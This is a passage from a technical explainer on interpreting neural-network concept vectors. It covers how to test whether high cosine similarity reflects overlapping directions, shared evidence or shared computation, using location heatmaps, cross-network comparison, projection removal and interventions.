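Some of this stability comes from using the same texts at every layer, because sampling errors from the choice of texts affect all the layers alike and make them look more similar. Gangloff estimated the reliability of a concept vector by comparing vectors from separate halves of its texts, which gave about 0.70 in the middle layers. At that reliability, two concepts with the same true direction but different texts would have a measured cosine of about 0.70, and a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. Cosines between adjacent layers can be higher than 0.70 because the layers share the same sampling errors.

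More texts raise this limit. Gangloff had 35 to 90 texts per concept. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors computed from separate sets of stories, the cosines were only 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per side, but 0.99 with 500.

Hollowell's similarity matrix for emotions was also stable, with a correlation of 0.999 between layer 31 and layers 27 to 34. But each transformer layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers would have similar matrices even if the layers between them did nothing with emotions. The earlier rise in similarity between layers, from 0.89 towards 0.999 across layers 22 to 26, is more informative because it suggests that the arrangement settles there.

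Scherbakov and colleagues compared the cosine similarities of all 536,130 pairs of their concepts across Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they ranked its similarities to the other 1,035 and correlated the rankings between models. The median correlation was 0.987, and one of the least consistent concepts, exact versus approximate solutions, had a correlation of 0.868. Because these are different models, shared layers can't explain the agreement. The researchers conclude that one of these models can be used in place of the others to study broad relations between concepts.

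That conclusion is reasonable for these stories, but all three models processed the same ones, so models that tracked only vocabulary would also agree. The result makes it unlikely that the relations are an accident of one model's training, but they could still come from patterns in the stories rather than from what the models learned about the concepts.

Hollowell also tested the emotion vectors on the passages of ordinary text that activated them most strongly. The similarities between emotions predicted which vectors were active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907. Some of this correlation is expected mathematically, because two vectors that point the same way have similar dot products with any hidden state. If hidden states were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' activity would equal their cosine.

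Changing the stories is a more direct check. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on stories written by each model. The overall arrangement of emotions was similar for both sets, as measured by linear CKA, but the valence direction depended on the set and was clearer with Gemma's stories in both models. Technical choices can matter even more. Hollowell cites a study by Jeong (2026) in which such choices reduced the agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 to 0.03.

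## How can reconstruction and similarity together test for shared structure?

People often take a high cosine between two concepts to mean that a network represents them with shared structure. That can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Example for cats and dogs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | The two concept vectors have a cosine well above chance | Take the dot product |
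| Shared evidence | The overlap comes from features that cats and dogs both have, such as fur | Split the dot product by location, or invert the overlapping part |
| Shared computation | Later layers use the overlapping part in the same way for both | Intervene on the activations |

Vectors can overlap even when the other two claims are false. If many of the cat photographs show a cat on a sofa, the "cat" vector partly encodes sofas. It may then have a high cosine similarity with the "sofa" vector, although cats and sofas don't look alike.

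Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this pattern in an image classifier's vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity faces. Attributes that often appeared together, such as beards and moustaches, had similar vectors, while attributes that rarely appeared together, such as moustaches and makeup, had opposing ones. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image, so two concepts might have similar vectors just because both usually appear in the centre.

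### Splitting a dot product by location

Many image networks average the vectors from all positions in a layer's grid before comparing two images. If the grid has n positions and α(p) is the vector at position p, the image's vector is

β = (1/n) Σ α(p).

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the similarity of images A and B is

β_A · β_B = (1/n) Σ α_A(p) · β_B,

with one term for each position in A. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, draw these terms as a heatmap on image A. Swapping the two images gives a heatmap on B, and dividing every term by the lengths of β_A and β_B splits the cosine in the same way.

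Suppose a layer has a 2 by 2 grid and two channels, one for animal faces and one for cushions. One photograph shows a cat on a sofa and the other a dog on a sofa:

| Position | Cat photograph | Dog photograph | Heatmap on the cat photograph | Heatmap on the dog photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
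| Bottom right | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Average (vectors) or total (heatmaps) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The dot product is 3, and the cushions contribute 2 of that. The photographs are similar mainly because of the sofas, even though both show a pet.

George Washington University's *What corresponding parts make two images similar?* points out that a heatmap on one image doesn't show which part of the other image a highlighted region matches. Splitting both vectors by position solves this, because the similarity is also a sum over every pair of positions. *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) uses this form. In the example, the two animal faces form one pair worth 1, and the cushions form four pairs worth 0.5 each.

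Some networks keep the highest value in each channel instead of the average. For these, Stylianou and colleagues give all the credit to the position with that value, or split it equally between tied positions. The two photographs then have the vectors (4, 4) and (4, 2), with a dot product of 24. The animal faces contribute 16 and the cushions 8, so most of the similarity now comes from the animal faces. The heatmap therefore depends on both what the network detects and how it combines positions.

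The same split works for concept vectors, which are averages over photographs as well as positions. Each position in each cat photograph contributes (α(p) − b) · v, divided by the total number of positions in all the cat photographs, where b is the baseline and v is the other concept's vector. To study the overlap between "cat" and "sofa", you could add up the contributions from sofas in the cat photographs and compare them with those from cats.

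### What the heatmaps have revealed

Stylianou and colleagues applied the method to networks that match photographs of landmarks, faces and hotel rooms. In one pair of landmark photographs, it highlighted a building that was in the foreground of one and the background of the other. Two rooms from different hotels matched because they had similar lights on their headboards. The researchers also searched for rooms with similar bedspreads by adding up only the contributions from the part of the picture that showed the bedspread.

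For 1,000 pairs of photographs in which both showed the same person, the ten channels that contributed most accounted for less than 30% of the similarity on average, so looking at only a few strong channels would have missed most of it.

In *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability*, Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) present a method to help people check whether two photographs show the same animal. The method pairs individual positions that are each other's closest match at an intermediate layer, keeps the pairs most relevant to the similarity score, and traces them back to pixels. They tested it on 34 sets of animal photographs and one set of building photographs.

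They measured how plausible the matches were by checking whether a single change of viewpoint could line them all up. When the network gave a correct and an incorrect pair similar scores, the matches tended to be more plausible for the correct pair in 29 of the 35 sets. The difference was large for giraffes, which have detailed coats, and absent for dog faces. So two pairs with the same cosine can be supported by quite different evidence.

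The split of the similarity by location is exact only when the vector is a sum over positions. Other layers, and tracing the similarity back to pixels, require approximations. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, pass the similarity score backwards through the network and divide it among pairs of inputs at each layer. They first tested this method on a small network trained to count matching digits in two sequences, where the correct explanation was known. It came closer to that explanation than three simpler methods did.

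They then applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier. Two photographs each showed a large animal, but their similarity came mainly from a small white calf at the edge of one. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity between frames came from the stationary corner flag. From the high score alone, someone might have concluded that the network recognised the player in different positions.

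Photographs of objects that usually appear together are a common source of error in CLIP. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) divided CLIP's similarity scores among pairs of caption words and image regions. When a photograph contained two different objects, pairing a word with the object it names raised the score in 97.1% of cases. Pairing the word with the other object lowered the score in 65.6% of cases, so in about a third of cases the wrong object raised the score or left it unchanged.

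They also examined about 200 failures for each of three models, in which less than 20% of a word's positive contributions fell on the right object. About half were scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where certain objects tend to occur together, so the cat-and-sofa problem also arises in real models. However, Moeller and colleagues caution that a transformer has already mixed information between positions by the layer they study, so a bright region may partly reflect its surroundings.

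### Comparing concepts in two networks

The vectors so far come from one network. Linear CKA can compare two networks, but it gives only one number for a whole layer. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares networks one concept at a time with a method called RSVC.

RSVC takes the photographs that a network assigns to one class, cuts them into patches and records the activations. It then approximates the table of activations A as a product:

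A ≈ UW.

Each of the ten rows of W is a concept vector, and U records how strongly each patch expresses each concept. To test whether a second network also represents a concept, RSVC fits a linear regression that predicts that concept's column of U from the second network's activations. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

Matching the two networks' concepts directly would be simpler but less reliable. One network's list might have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other's has a separate concept for each. Neither separate concept matches the combined one well, but a regression can add them together.

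To check the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two classifiers on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square added. For the first classifier, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider, so it helped to identify that species. For the second, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first classifier, and the second classifier's similarity score for it was about 0. The scores for two other concepts, the eider's black and white plumage and the water behind it, remained high.

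They then compared four pairs of ordinary image networks. Most concepts had scores above 0.6, and the differences between networks came mainly from concepts with medium similarity and medium importance. A few concepts were important to one network and poorly represented in the other. For instance, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and too low for people lifting them.

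A low similarity score might not matter if it came from patches that don't affect the label. To check this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's values in the first network with those predicted from the other network, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the first network. As a baseline, they did the same with values predicted from the first network's own activations. Lower similarity led to larger changes in the output and more changed labels for important concepts, but had no effect on the class scores for unimportant ones.

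This replacement test intervenes on the activations, so it is good evidence that the differences matter to the network that has the concept. It doesn't show that two networks with a high score use the concept in the same way, because only one of them runs with the changed activations.

Extracting concepts from each network separately can also hide small differences, as Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona found in *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025). They compared two versions of a digit classifier, with 94% and 98% accuracy. A method that extracts concepts separately gave nearly identical pictures for both, because it displayed the digits with the highest concept values, while the versions differed mainly on less certain ones. Their method, RDX, instead searches for groups of images that are close together in one network and far apart in the other. It found groups of digits that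 only the weaker version represented as similar.

### Removing the overlap and inverting the result

A heatmap shows where an overlap comes from, and a decoder can show what it looks like. First, split concept vector a into a part along concept vector b and the rest:

a = (a · b / ‖b‖²) b + rest.

In the earlier example with three neurons, the centred vectors were (1, 0, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1, −1) for "dog". The part of "cat" along "dog" is (0, 0.5, −0.5), and the rest is (1, −0.5, −0.5). The squared cosine is the share of the squared length of "cat" that lies along "dog", so a cosine of 0.5 means a quarter. Even at a cosine of 0.7, about half of the squared length is perpendicular to "dog".

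The following test is an illustration, not a published experiment:

1. Record a layer's activations for a photograph of a cat on a sofa.
2. Make one copy without the part of "cat" along "dog" and another without the rest of "cat".
3. For each copy, make two controls by subtracting a vector of the same length, once in a random direction and once along an unrelated concept, such as "bridge".
4. Invert the original activations and all the copies with the same decoder and random seeds, and compare the pictures.
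5. Repeat the test with "sofa" in place of "dog".

Removing a part from real activations is better than inverting the part alone, because the decoder has never received a part on its own. Using the same seeds, as Neukirch and colleagues did when they weakened concepts, keeps random differences out of the comparison.

If "cat" and "dog" overlap because the animals look alike, removing the part along "dog" should change the cat's fur, ears or legs but not the sofa. If "cat" and "sofa" overlap because the two often share a background, removing the part along "sofa" should change the cushions without affecting the cat. A change that also appears in the controls is not evidence about the overlap. Removing the part along an unrelated concept is a stricter control than removing the part along a random direction, because photographs vary along the concept's direction, whereas a decoder may ignore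 most random directions.

A generative decoder's prior could still add cushions whenever the activations suggest a cat. A check without a decoder takes less work. One can recompute the "cat" vector from photographs that contain sofas no more often than the baseline photographs do, and balance the "sofa" photographs for cats in the same way. If the cosine falls to the chance level, the overlap came from the choice of photographs. Gangloff's word-statistics control serves the same purpose for text.

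### The "necktie" direction

Erogullari and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They used a face autoencoder with a diffusion model as its decoder. When they added the "necktie" direction to a face's vector, the new picture gained a necktie, but also features such as a moustache and glasses, which often occur with neckties in the training photographs.

They then adjusted all the concept vectors together to make them nearly perpendicular, while keeping each one fitted to its own examples. The new "necktie" direction added the tie with much less effect on other features. They judged these pictures by eye and compared only the two versions of the direction, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

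Erogullari and colleagues did measure the effect in a second experiment. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The classifier learned to rely on the timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp direction from its activations slightly improved accuracy on photographs with timestamps but greatly reduced it on clean ones. Subtracting the adjusted direction worked well on both. The heatmap for the original direction also covered the white box, while the one for the adjusted direction was mostly limited to the timestamp.

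However, making vectors perpendicular removes both genuine and accidental overlap. "Cat" and "dog" should arguably share a direction for fur, but penalising every dot product would push them apart. If the penalty is too strong, the vectors no longer fit their concepts at all.

Removing one named component and measuring the remaining similarity is more informative. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of "eggplant" and "tomato", which are related only because both are vegetables. Suppose "vegetable" is (1, 0, 0), "eggplant" is (1, 1, 0) and "tomato" is (1, 0, 1). "Eggplant" and "tomato" have a cosine of 0.5, but removing the part of each along "vegetable" leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. For "cat" and "sofa", you could remove the part along a "living room" vector. If the similarity disappears,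 the shared setting is a likely explanation for it.

For text, *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) changes a concept in a sentence's vector and then reconstructs a sentence from the edited vector, so people can read what else changed.

### Perpendicular does not mean independent

It is tempting to conclude that perpendicular concepts don't affect each other. But suppose a layer has two units, "cat" is (1, 0) and "sofa" is (0, 1), and a unit in the next layer outputs

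max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The output is 0 for a cat alone, 0 for a sofa alone and 1 for both together. Adding "cat" therefore changes the output only when the sofa is present, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0. Without the max function, adding "cat" would always raise the output by 1.

The same thing happens in language models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that removing one of two perpendicular directions can weaken the other in later layers.

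*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that perpendicular directions can also be statistically dependent. If every activation vector has length one, a vector whose dot product with the "cat" direction is 1 must have a dot product of 0 with every direction perpendicular to "cat", such as "sofa". Knowing how strongly the layer represents "cat" therefore gives some information about how strongly it represents "sofa".

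Conversely, a network can use concepts separately even when their directions overlap. Let "cat" be (1, 0) and "sofa" be (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. A layer that contains 2 units of "cat" and 3 of "sofa" outputs (5, 3). In the next layer, a unit with weights (1, −1) gets 2, the exact amount of "cat", and a unit with weights (0, 1) gets 3, the exact amount of "sofa". Perfect separation requires at least as many neurons as concepts, so some interference is hard to avoid in superposition.

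Taking the dot product with "cat" itself would give 5 and mix the two concepts. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse this kind of reading. If all feature vectors have length one, adding an amount δ of one feature changes the reading of another by δ times their dot product. They derive an upper limit on the resulting error in the output. The part of it that comes from the intervention is proportional to

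δ²(d − 1)μ,

where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared dot product between them. The derivation assumes that the readings affect the output's scores linearly, which rules out interactions like the one between the cat and the sofa above.

They also tested the idea on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They inserted a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They penalised overlap between the directions and then retrained the language model around them. Its accuracy on mathematical word problems didn't change significantly, and interventions on single features became more isolated. In one example, when they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman but still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. So reducing overlap seems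 to help isolate interventions, at least in a model retrained for the purpose.

### Testing for shared computation

Like other reconstructions, pictures made from edited activations, such as those with swapped colours from SigLIP2, don't show whether later layers use the edited part. Suppose a layer has three neurons, for fur, whiskers and a long snout. Cats produce (1, 1, 0) and dogs (1, 0, 1), so the cosine is 0.5. The next layer computes

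cat score = fur + whiskers,
dog score = 2 × snout.

The overlap comes entirely from fur, which both animals have. A heatmap would highlight the fur in both photographs, and a good decoder would remove it from both reconstructions when the fur neuron is set to zero. But zeroing the neuron lowers the cat score for the cat photograph from 2 to 1 and leaves the dog score for the dog photograph at 2, so only the cat score depends on fur. Of these tests, only running the rest of the network after the change reveals this difference.

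A stronger version of this test uses a direction learned from one set of inputs on another. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) does this with relative clauses, such as "that the authors wrote" in "the book that the authors wrote". It changes the part of a language model's activations that encodes whether a word is inside such a clause, then checks whether the predicted words change as English grammar requires. It also tests whether a change learned from one type of relative clause has the right effect on other types. If it does, the model processes the types partly the same way.

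For cats and dogs, you could learn the fur direction from cat photographs, remove it from the activations for dog photographs, and check whether the dog score falls as the cat score did. The unrelated concept is a useful control too, because removing any large component might lower the score.
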